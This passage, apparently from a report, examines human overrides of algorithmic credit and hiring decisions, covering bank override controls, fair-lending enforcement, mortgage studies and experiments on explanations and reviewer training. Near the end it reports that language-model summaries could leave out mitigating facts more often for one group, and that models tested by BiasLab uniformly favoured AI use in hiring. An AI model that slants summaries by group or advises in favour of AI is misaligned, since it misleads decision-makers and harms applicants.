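The pair also ran a lending version, in which participants predicted whether loan applicants would default. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk on this work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that people who saw risk scores in the two settings showed additional bias and became more risk-averse.

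Greater aversion to risk matters because a loan decision involves more than predicting default. An underwriter may also care about giving a first loan to someone with a thin credit record. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that more accurate predictions may not improve decisions if scores lead people to focus on risk at the expense of other values. Two underwriters could agree that an applicant has a 12% chance of default, but the one who has just seen that figure displayed in red might be quicker to refuse the loan.

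*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that participants in this kind of study are not experts and make predictions rather than decisions, but it still describes such experiments as useful for finding general patterns in how people work with algorithms.

### When reviewers reduce the gap

People's preferences can also work against a model's bias. At Jobindex, a Danish job portal, Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men from the CV database, using a ratio similar to the adverse impact ratio.

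| How candidates were chosen | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters searching without the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters' own searches after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| List and later searches combined | 0.85 |

Recruiters corrected much of the AI's imbalance when they picked from its list, but most of their advantage over unaided recruiters came from their later searches. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is small, though, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives a gap of 0.063, but the paper's averages imply 0.041.

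Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously. The results by profession give this explanation mixed support. Women's contact rate was 1.39 times men's for executive and board positions and 0.73 times men's for childcare jobs, so in both fields recruiters favoured the sex with fewer CVs. But the ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.49 for iron and metal work, where women are also scarce. Women had the higher contact rate in only 13 of 87 categories.

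Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio. This doesn't rule out personal preferences as a cause, because if most recruiters shared the same assumptions about who makes a good electrician, they would produce similar gaps. Because Jobindex hides candidates' gender, its recruiters also had less chance to act on a preference than an underwriter who sees a name.

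### Why one group followed the AI and the other did not

The professionals in the Commission's study mostly discounted the AI. They chose the better-graded applicant 55% of the time when the grades clearly differed. Participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment mostly followed the AI, choosing a white majority 90% of the time when it recommended only white candidates for high-paid jobs.

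The most obvious difference is that the Washington study made its candidates equally good, so even a slight influence could decide the choice. The Commission's applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave participants other reasons to choose between them.

A simple model suggests how much this could explain. Suppose a reviewer adds a fixed amount w to their opinion of whichever candidate the AI favours, and without advice their opinion of the difference between two candidates is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The chance of choosing the favoured candidate is then Φ(w/s). A rate of 90% requires w/s of about 1.28, and a rate of 55% requires about 0.13. If both groups gave the advice the same weight, the opinions of the Commission's participants would have to vary ten times as much as those of Washington's participants. This comparison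 is rough because Washington's participants had a different task, picking three people out of five. But six facts about a stranger seem unlikely to produce a tenfold difference, so the Commission's participants probably gave the advice less weight as well.

The procedure may have encouraged that, because participants had just written down their own preferences and seen them next to the AI's. This made every disagreement obvious and may have committed them to their own criteria. Washington's participants did not write down their preferences. The warning that the generic AI could discriminate is a less convincing explanation, because people discounted the fair AI just as much after hearing that it would help them avoid discrimination.

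Workload probably contributed too. Washington's participants had to read five résumés under time pressure, so the AI's shortlist saved them effort. The Commission's grades saved very little, because the two short columns of facts took only seconds to read. Complex tasks and short deadlines can both increase reliance on a machine's advice, according to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed.

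Professional experience is another possible cause, since the Commission recruited people who hire and lend for a living, while the Washington study recruited from a general online panel. However, hiring experience did not help predict choices in the Washington study. Separating these causes would take an experiment that varies them one at a time, for instance by giving the same bankers both closely matched and clearly different applicants, with and without stating their preferences first.

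The same underwriter could accept whatever the model recommends for two similar borderline applicants and, on the same day, ignore its recommendation when the file is short and the underwriter has a firm idea of what a reliable borrower looks like. A lender could find out which is happening by including both close and clear cases in the test files described earlier, some with recommendations and some without.

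## Overrides in lending and what loan data show

Banks have recorded overrides for decades, so lending offers evidence from real decisions as well as from experiments. US bank supervisors call it a high-side override when a lender refuses an applicant whose score passed the cutoff, and a low-side override when a lender approves an applicant whose score failed it. With a cutoff of 600, refusing someone who scored 640 is a high-side override, and approving someone who scored 590 is a low-side one.

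The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also applies these terms to prices. *Fair Lending* (2023), the OCC's handbook for bank examiners, defines a high-side override as charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates and a low-side override as charging less. So staff who never change an approval could still treat groups differently through the interest rates they set.

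### Why lenders allow overrides

Credit scores omit much that is relevant to a loan. An applicant with a score of 640 may lose her job the day after applying, or the lender may be unable to verify her income. An applicant with a score of 590 may have paid his rent on time for ten years, which the score may not include. LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo wrote in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's 2003 collection that overrides are most frequent when a score omits important risk factors.

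Banning overrides would also cause harm. In the same collection, Longhofer described two ways mortgage lenders could respond if they could no longer use judgement on uncertain applications. They could refuse all of these applications, which would hurt minority and lower-income applicants most. Or they could approve more of them automatically and raise prices to cover the extra defaults, and lower-income applicants would find the higher prices hardest to afford.

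Longhofer also thought lenders might override refusals too rarely. A careful second look takes effort, and the investors who buy mortgages from lenders may not want a loan that a model rejected.

Some overrides have little to do with credit risk. A bank might approve a weak application because the applicant is related to an important customer. The OCC tells examiners that this may be lawful even if the bank refuses a similar applicant from a protected group who has no such connection. If applicants outside the protected group have more of these connections, such loans will widen the gap in approval rates.

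### How a controlled override works

Suppose the invented lender receives an application for a $6,000 loan from someone with a score of 592, who missed three payments last year while she was in hospital. The lender's policy allows staff to approve applicants below the cutoff for listed reasons, including a documented illness from which the applicant has recovered. The underwriter selects the code for that reason and attaches the hospital's letter and the applicant's recent bank statements.

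The policy also limits the underwriter's authority, for instance to loans of up to $10,000 and scores no more than 15 points below the cutoff. Cases within those limits still need a second underwriter's signature, and a senior colleague decides the rest. The second underwriter should read the file before seeing the first's recommendation, which may otherwise anchor their judgment, as a model's score can.

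The system then logs the score, the cutoff, the decision, the reason code, the documents and both underwriters' names. It should also log proposed overrides that the second underwriter rejected, which would otherwise look like ordinary refusals. An analyst outside the underwriting team uses the log to compare groups.

Reason codes help only if they are specific. The OCC warns examiners about frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a reason, and about policies that list several criteria without indicating which matters most. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, states in *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems* (2005) that the risk of discrimination rises with how much discretion staff have and how many of them can override a score.

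Strict controls can also block good decisions. If a lender caps low-side overrides at 5% of failing scores and reaches the cap on the 20th of the month, it will refuse an applicant on the 21st whose hospital letter would have justified an override a few days earlier.

### Comparing groups with similar scores

Suppose underwriters can override the invented lender's original model, and the log for the year looks like this.

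| Score | Type of override | Group A: cases | Group A: overridden | Group B: cases | Group B: overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 or more | High-side | 3,800 | 38 (1.0%) | 640 | 6 (0.9%) |
| 600–619 | High-side | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 580–599 | Low-side | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 400 | 48 (12%) |
| Below 580 | Low-side | 1,600 | 40 (2.5%) | 760 | 19 (2.5%) |

Overall, underwriters approved 11.3% of group A's applicants with failing scores and 5.8% of group B's. About half of this difference comes from how close the scores were to the cutoff. Half of group A's failing applicants were within 20 points of it, compared with about a third of group B's, and underwriters are more willing to make exceptions for near misses. If they had approved 20% of near misses in both groups, group B's overall rate would have risen only to 8.5%.

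The other half comes from applicants with similar scores. Among applicants scoring 580 to 599, underwriters approved 20% of group A and 12% of group B. That gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those scoring 600 to 619, underwriters refused 10% of group B and 5% of group A. This is weaker evidence because the range includes only 200 applicants from group B, and the gap is a little over twice its standard error.

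The adverse impact ratio hardly reflects this, falling from 0.70 to 0.69. If underwriters had overridden group B's scores near the cutoff at the same rates as group A's, 42 more people in group B would have received loans, and the ratio would have risen to 0.73.

Applicants in Group A who narrowly missed the cutoff might still have had larger savings, for example. The analyst would have to compare the reason codes and supporting documents, or use a regression to account for such factors, before concluding that underwriters treated the groups differently.

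The log may also cover too little of the business. Dan Immergluck, a researcher on access to credit, warned in the San Francisco collection that a lender could in effect outsource discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers and record few itself. He also described a company that owns two lenders, a bank serving mostly white borrowers and another firm that reaches mostly nonwhite borrowers through brokers. If only the bank allows overrides, white applicants will get most of the benefit, even if the bank treats its own applicants equally.

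### Deposit Guaranty National Bank

*United States of America v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank* (1999) shows what can happen without these controls. The Justice Department's complaint concerns home improvement loans from January 1995 to April 1998. The bank operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, and customers typically asked for about $5,000.

The bank scored about two-thirds of the applications. Its system gave points for items such as income and time in the current job, and also used credit history. Loan officers in the branches could then refuse people who had passed or approve people who had failed. The OCC began an examination in January 1997 and found many decisions that contradicted the scores. Individual officers had made these decisions using inconsistent, poorly documented criteria, and the bank had not monitored them adequately.

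From 1995 to 1997, the bank refused 830 of 2,597 Black applicants (32.0%) and 493 of 5,513 white applicants (8.9%). The approval rates were 68.0% and 91.1%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. These figures do not isolate the effect of overrides, because they include applications that the bank never scored and do not account for differences in applicants' credit.

The OCC analyzed the scored applications and concluded that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants, after accounting for the bank's other underwriting factors. The government alleged that loan officers made high-side overrides more often, and low-side overrides less often, when the applicant was Black. The complaint does not give the override rates.

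Deposit Guaranty denied the allegations and said the disparities had non-discriminatory reasons. It settled with the Justice Department without a trial or an admission, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required the bank to put $3 million into a compensation fund. The sum was based on an average of $12,000 for each refused application, which implies about 250 people.

By then, the bank had a new owner. First American Corporation bought it in May 1998 and ended the branch officers' power to override scores. The settlement required the successor bank, First American National Bank, to keep decisions out of the branches and to continue its own system of controls:

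- A central unit decided applications, and senior underwriters took a second look at every refusal.
- A committee compared decisions every week to check that they were consistent.
- The bank limited the percentage of scores that staff could override, and only a small number of senior managers could make exceptions to policy.
- Staff analysed lending every month, including disparities by race, and a committee of the board reviewed the results every quarter.

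The settlement does not report whether the gap narrowed after these changes. Central underwriting loses whatever a loan officer learned from meeting the applicant, unless the officer records it in the file.

### What bank examiners ask

OCC examiners ask a bank how many high-side and low-side overrides it made, who could make them, what criteria staff used, how staff documented their reasons and what reports managers received. They may then test statistically whether override rates were similar across groups and whether staff treated similar applicants consistently.

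If examiners compare files by hand, they start with the exceptions. Suppose a bank approved a white applicant with a score of 584 because he had worked for the same employer for ten years. The examiners look for Black applicants whom the bank refused even though they scored at least 584 and had been in their jobs just as long. For high-side overrides, the examiners reverse the comparison. If the bank refused a Black applicant with a score of 640 because she had recently moved house, they look for white applicants who had also just moved and whom the bank approved with scores of 640 or less. The bank then has to explain any matches.

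Two underwriters may reasonably disagree about applicants with different strengths and weaknesses, but the OCC does not accept a "close call" as an explanation when similar applicants got different decisions. It also tells examiners to be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the loan officer can name a specific fact related to creditworthiness.

Examiners also look for unequal treatment that occurs before the model produces a score, which would not appear in an override log. The FDIC's 2005 article gives the example of a lender that counts white applicants' bonuses and overtime as income but counts only base salary for Hispanic applicants. The model then calculates each score correctly from unequal data. To find such cases, the OCC suggests comparing 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored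 just above it. The examiner checks whether staff described both groups' qualifications in the same way and gave both groups the same help.

The August 2025 edition of the FDIC's *Fair Lending* procedures is more permissive about second reviews than the ban on disparate treatment might suggest. A bank may select the proposed refusals of protected-group applicants and compare them with approved applications from similarly qualified people in the comparison group, provided it only checks that it has applied its standards evenly. If the bank applies easier standards to the selected group, or states that this is the review's purpose, the FDIC treats that as evidence of disparate treatment. Fifth Third Bank's weekly committee on refusals of minority applicants could be lawful under this approach if it used the same standards for everyone.

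The override comparisons test for disparate treatment, and both agencies' procedures still include them. In July 2025, the OCC removed references to disparate impact from its handbook, so its examiners can no longer turn to the handbook for guidance on testing whether a neutral override policy burdens one group more than another.

Examiners may also give overrides less attention than the written procedures suggest. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far they look back, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. A pattern of biased overrides on $5,000 loans could harm many applicants without threatening the bank's finances.

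### Mortgage decisions by software and people

Deposit Guaranty is a single bank with unusually weak controls. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares software's recommendations with lenders' decisions across much of the US mortgage market, using confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year fixed-rate mortgages.

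Lenders had run each application through one of three automated underwriting systems linked to government mortgage programmes. These systems assess risk and eligibility without using race or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriters make the final decision and do not have to follow the system's recommendation. The loan officer who deals with the applicant usually passes the file to a separate department, so the underwriter may never meet the applicant.

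The study represents the two decisions as

D_software = g(X, u)  and  D_lender = h(X\*, u, w, r) + e,

where D is 1 for a refusal, or for a recommendation short of approval, and 0 otherwise. X stands for factors that the researchers could observe, such as the credit score, and u for factors that the software used but the researchers could not see, such as savings. The lender may have corrected some of the observed information (X\*), considered other factors (w) or taken account of race (r). The last term, e, is human error. Disparate treatment means that changing r alone would change the average decision. The researchers could not observe u or w, so they had to judge indirectly how much of any remaining gap came from race.

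| Gap compared with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: not recommended, before adjustment | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lender: refused, before adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender: refused, adjusted for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender: refused, also adjusted for credit score, debts, income and other factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

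If lenders had followed the software in every case, the gap between Black and white applicants would have been almost as wide, since lenders' decisions added about 0.6 points to it. Most of the gap reflected differences in the measured risk factors. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants, and larger debts relative to their incomes. Discrimination elsewhere, such as in employment, may have contributed to those differences, but the study did not try to measure that.

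Rough estimates from the study's rounded averages show that lenders often overrode the software. They refused about 11% of the Black applicants it had recommended, compared with 6% of the white applicants. They approved about 39% of the Black applicants it had not recommended, compared with about half of the white applicants. These estimates do not account for differences in risk, but after adjusting for the factors they could observe, Bhutta and colleagues still found that lenders were more likely to override positive recommendations for minority applicants and negative recommendations for white applicants.

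The remaining 2-point gap for Black applicants amounts to about 13,500 additional refusals over the two years. Bhutta and colleagues argue that discrimination explains at most part of it. Many lenders impose "overlays", requirements stricter than the software's. If a lender demands larger savings from everyone, it will refuse more applicants from a group with less wealth, even if its underwriters ignore race.

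To test this, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants and compared that with the lender's unexplained gap. The gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the most lenient third. Borrowers at stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often than their credit scores and debts would predict, so the extra requirements probably detected some real risk.

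This is good evidence that overlays contribute to the gap, but it does not rule out bias. A strict lender refuses more people of every race, and its staff may also have more opportunities to judge some applicants harshly. Overlays also explain the gap less completely for Asian applicants. The software rated them almost the same as white applicants with similar observed characteristics, yet lenders refused them at a rate 1.4 percentage points higher.

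Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially for Asian and Hispanic applicants. Unequal help with paperwork could produce such refusals even if the underwriter judged the finished file fairly. In a separate survey, Black borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork, after the researchers accounted for differences in the borrowers and their loans. The survey covered only people who had obtained mortgages, so it can't show how much unequal service contributed to refusals.

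The unexplained gaps are much smaller than the gap of about 8 points that Munnell and colleagues estimated for Black and Hispanic applicants in an influential study of lending in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to better compliance with fair-lending law, and caution that discrimination could increase again if enforcement weakened. They still report an unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points in the version of their study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

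Bhutta and colleagues tested mainly for disparate treatment, not disparate impact. Their results do not show whether the overlays themselves are justified, particularly if the government already bears most of the default risk.

In the same data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points wider at financial technology companies, which lend online and automate more of the process, than at other lenders. This conflicts with research on loans from 2009 to 2015, summarized in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. In that research, lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference.

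The two studies cover different years and use different data. Bhutta and colleagues also object that the published version of the earlier research does not account for credit scores and other important factors. Their estimates are more convincing because their data contain those factors, although the category of online lenders includes companies that use very different amounts of human review.

### Experiments with car loans and business loans

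In most loan data, people and software handle different applications, so differences in results may come from the applicants. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, avoided this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to a human or machine underwriter.

Loans underwritten by the machine earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms. If 10% of the loans underwritten by people had defaulted, about 9.3% of the machine's would have. Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates, which don't benefit borrowers.

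*Rise of the Machines*, the version published in 2024, reports that people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on risky and complicated ones, while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that use a referral band to send their most difficult files to people. People may still do better when a file contains information the model cannot use, but a complicated application does not necessarily contain any.

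People also performed worse near thresholds where their interests could conflict with the lender's. For instance, an underwriter under pressure to complete more loans might interpret an applicant's income generously if that moved the loan into a better category. In a discussion of the study, Indarte (2021) says the shortfalls were largest where the gains from strategic manipulation were highest. A second signature from someone who gains nothing from the loan might remove that incentive, but more training in credit risk would not.

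The experiment compared people with full automation. It did not test people who could override a model's recommendation, and its published results cover profit and default but not differences between racial groups. An automated system can be more profitable and still refuse reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another, as Alcarva's comparison of credit models suggested.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) comes closer to testing overrides. It describes a field experiment in which some lenders could adjust a machine-generated credit assessment with a slider. Their adjustments added useful information about risk. However, the borrowers were businesses, so the experiment does not show whether underwriters would adjust consumers' scores fairly across racial groups.

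Evidence on race comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned businesses obtained these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses.

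Removing human bias may explain part of that increase, but automation also made small loans cheaper to issue and customers far from a branch easier to serve. The government bore the credit risk, so lenders did not need to predict who would repay. The study is therefore better evidence about unequal access and service than about overrides of a credit score.

Models can also lose their advantage when conditions change. In recent research, Khoei finds that default rates on car loans worsened substantially under automated underwriting relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, particularly among higher-risk borrowers. These borrowers' jobs and incomes were more vulnerable to the disruption, and the models had been trained on data from a period with nothing like it. A human underwriter could have known that a restaurant had closed before its employees' credit records showed any missed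 payments.

Knowing that the restaurant where an applicant worked had closed would usually justify a high-side override, because the applicant's score would still reflect a steady job. If one group worked disproportionately in restaurants, such overrides would lower its approval rate even if underwriters applied the same rule to everyone. A lender would have to check that its underwriters also refused applicants from other groups whose employers had closed.

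## Explanations, training and other aids to reviewers

Lenders can try to help underwriters who miss a model's errors or override it unevenly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that the usual help is enough. Its paper *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions that many firms make about oversight, including that reviewers know when to intervene and have the authority to do so, and that explaining a model's output makes them better at it. Explanations are the most studied form of help.

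### Explanations of a score

An explanation in a credit system is often a list of inputs with positive and negative weights. The invented lender's underwriter might see this list for an applicant with a score of 592:

| Input | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Starting point for all applicants | 650 |
| Two late payments in the past year | −30 |
| Uses 85% of available credit | −25 |
| Postcode | −15 |
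| Six years in current job | +12 |
| **Score** | **592** |

In a simple model, such as a logistic regression, software can calculate each input's effect on the output directly from the input's value and weight. For more complicated models, programs such as LIME estimate these effects by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. These explanations are meant to help underwriters notice when the model has relied on something it shouldn't, and override it.

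Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how explanations affect people's reliance on AI recommendations. They recruited 600 people online, and each read 14 short biographies and decided, with an AI's recommendation, whether the person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation, a second saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw gendered words highlighted, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlighting came from two real models that made the same 14 recommendations, so only the explanations differed. The AI made six errors, all in line with gender stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

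*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that participants who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw job-related words highlighted. But they did not override it more accurately. Participants were right 59.5% of the time with no explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

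Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Highlighting gendered words halved that gap to about 10 points, because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. A lender that tracked only the gap would have thought the gendered explanations were helping reviewers find errors.

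The participants were not recruiters, and they earned only five pence for each correct answer. Experts might use explanations better, but the Supervisor cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their choices became less accurate when the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases instead of weights. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that examples were better than lists of inputs at helping people judge when to rely on an AI, partly because the examples indicated when a prediction was unreliable. An underwriter might see that three of the five most similar borrowers repaid despite low scores. However, the lender has repayment records only for people it approved.

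### Why a proxy defeats the explanation

The chart shows the postcode but not the ethnic make-up of the district. A model can also spread the same effect over several inputs, taking off six points for a short credit history, four for the type of bank account and five for a recent move. A reviewer would see no reason to question any of these deductions.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compares direct bias with bias through a proxy. Its 350 participants in the United States predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers added a gender to each applicant and made late repayment more common among women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender and a model that used it. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and a model that penalized women's colleges.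 In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's rate was 0.67 times the men's.

Explanations helped participants recognize the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalize the model's predictions. Explanations also made participants more accurate, but this is not very reassuring, because the researchers had built the gender difference into the repayment data.

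Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model failed the four-fifths benchmark. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges were associated with women. Without explanations, receiving both disclosures made participants more likely to call the model unfair but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. In the university version, decisions became fairer only when participants had explanations as well as both disclosures. They apparently needed to know both that the model failed the benchmark and which part of a file to distrust.

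A lender can give underwriters that information only after it has measured the gap and traced the proxy. By then it could change the model, which would help every applicant and not just those whose files reach a reviewer.

### Showing the model's bias beside each recommendation

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an aid that shows reviewers information about groups. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three stages varied. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts.

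Daish and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which each participant denied parole to Black and to white candidates, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was smallest with the charts, and they conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

But a gap measured this way shrinks as people make more decisions, even if they have no bias. If someone decides by tossing a coin for each of n candidates of each race, the expected gap is C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

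| Stage | Decisions | Participants' average gap | Expected gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Participants were not choosing at random, since they were right about 60% of the time, and Daish and colleagues say a simulation ruled out a significant effect from the number of decisions. But the match is so close that the study gives little reason to think the charts reduced racial bias. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions at each stage would settle the question.

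### Judging before seeing the output

A lender could hide the model's output until the underwriter has recorded a provisional decision, so that the score cannot anchor it. The Supervisor suggests this for non-urgent tasks and notes that some clinicians who read scans with AI already work this way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce overreliance.

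The provisional decisions would also let a lender measure the model's influence. Suppose underwriters provisionally approve 50% of each group's files in the referral band. After seeing the scores, they approve 49% in group A and 41% in group B. The scores may contain real information about risk, but the lender knows that the scores are lowering approvals mainly in group B and can investigate why.

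Reviewers who decide independently of the model can still be biased. In the European Commission's experiment, participants wrote down their preferences beforehand and largely ignored the AI, but German participants still favoured German applicants.

### Hiding protected characteristics

In a 2004 experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Removing names from an underwriter's screen takes away that cue, but others may remain in the documents, such as a degree from a women's college or a letter from a maternity ward.

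Hiding gender also makes it harder for a reviewer to notice that a model treats women worse. But showing it may not help, because the participants who saw gender in Goyal's charts recognized the bias and still accepted fewer women. Reviewers may also object to any use of gender, even one that corrects an error. Schoeffer and colleagues describe research in which people's objections to such inputs changed after they learned that removing the inputs could harm disadvantaged groups.

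A lender can avoid part of this dilemma by hiding the characteristics from underwriters and giving them to an analyst who compares decisions afterwards.

### Bias tests and training

The University of Washington hiring experiment included an implicit association test, which many companies use in bias training. Participants sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and the software measures whether they are faster when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words. The test takes about five minutes. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards.

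The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) reported that bias "dropped 13%" when the test came first. The paper's statistics support a weaker claim. Among participants who took the test first, the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs was about 13% higher, and the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs was about 13% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

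Both shifts went against stereotypes, although the second meant fewer interviews for Asian candidates. Wilson and colleagues did not find that the test made people less likely to follow a biased AI in particular. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices. The experiment measured choices made minutes after the test, so it does not show whether an annual training session would change an underwriter's decisions in the following months.

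Training can instead cover the model's mistakes. The Supervisor recommends showing reviewers a sample of cases in which the system failed, and cites research on industrial control rooms that found less automation bias among people who had experienced failures during training. A lender could have new underwriters work through refusals based on merged credit records or unread income. This would teach them to recognize those errors, but not necessarily others.

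### Guidance and feedback

Professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for clearer rules on when to override. From 2014 to 2019, software at Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the Supervisor reports that they had no clear guidelines on when to do so, too little training and too much work. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Because of these other problems, the case does not show how much guidance alone can achieve.

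Useful guidance for a loan desk would be specific. A lender might tell underwriters to override a refusal when a document contradicts one of the model's inputs, to report suspected proxies to the team that maintains the model, and never to override because an applicant seems trustworthy. The lender should also state whether it is worse to override a correct decision or to accept a wrong one, since reviewers need to know this to decide how sure they should be before objecting.

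Some experimental evidence supports giving reviewers feedback on past decisions. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes an experiment Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. An explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both their ability to identify the bias and their decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best when the task, the algorithm and the person stay the same.

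Underwriters learn how a lending decision turned out only if the loan was approved, and even then slowly. An underwriter who makes 12 low-side overrides a year, each with a 10% chance of default, can expect about one default and cannot tell from that whether her judgement is good.

Planted test cases can fill this gap because the lender knows the right answer in advance. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they found the threat, so the method trains them as well as testing them. A lender could also tell underwriters immediately whether they caught a planted error.

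### Summaries written by language models

A language model can summarize a long application in a few paragraphs and suggest a decision. *BiasLab* (2026), which presents a method for measuring bias in such models, notes that employers already use them to summarize candidates' profiles, draft screening criteria and rank applicants. Any preference the model has can then influence the person who decides.

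Unlike a score, a summary also affects which facts the reviewer reads. If an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital, one summary might read "three missed payments in the past year", and another "three missed payments during a hospital stay, with none since". Both are accurate, but only the second gives the underwriter a reason to consider an override. If the model left out such circumstances more often for one group, reviewers could make unequal decisions even if they treated every summary alike.

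If one model produces the score and another explains it, the written rationale may also be plausible without describing how the first model reached its answer. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that conveyed no information about an AI could produce as much trust as real ones. Fluent prose might be at least as persuasive, but the experiments described so far used scores, grades, charts and highlighted words, so they do not measure how written rationales affect discrimination.

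A lender can test the summaries before using them. It could copy 200 files that contain mitigating circumstances, changing only the name to suggest another ethnic group, and compare how often the summaries of each version mention those circumstances. It should also measure how underwriters decide with the summary, with the full file and with both, because even a balanced summary can discourage them from opening the file. *BiasLab* warns against asking a model whether to use AI in hiring, because the models it tested uniformly favoured its use.

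### Testing oversight before relying on it

Walter proposed in 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that developers of high-risk systems should have to test whether human oversight works. The simplest test compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened without intervention. If people fail to prevent harm or make it worse, he argues, nobody should rely on their oversight as a safeguard. In The Parliament Magazine, he called for randomized trials and argued that if reviewers cannot prevent a system's bias, firms should not use the system in its current form. The Supervisor also wants standard measures of how well oversight performs, because without them oversight may become a formality.

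For a loan desk, such a test could use 600 refused applications, 300 from each group, divided among 12 underwriters. In each group, 100 refusals are wrongful because staff have put an error in the model's data and left evidence of the error elsewhere in the file. The other 200 are sound. The errors have to be equally hard to find in both groups, or differences in difficulty will look like unequal treatment.

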